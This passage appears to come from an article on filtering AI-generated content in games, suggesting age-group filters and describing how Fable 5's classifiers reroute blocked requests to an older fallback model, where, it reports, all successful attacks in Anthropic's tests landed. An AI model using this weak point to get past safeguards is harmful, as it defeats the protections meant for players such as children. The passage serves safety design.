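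A game studio could do something similar on a smaller scale by choosing a model already trained to avoid content that is unacceptable in every version of the game, then setting a different filter for each age group.

It would also have to decide what players hear after a block. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic sends it to an older, less capable model instead of refusing. This is more helpful than an error message, but the older model must also be safe. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 occurred on the fallback model.
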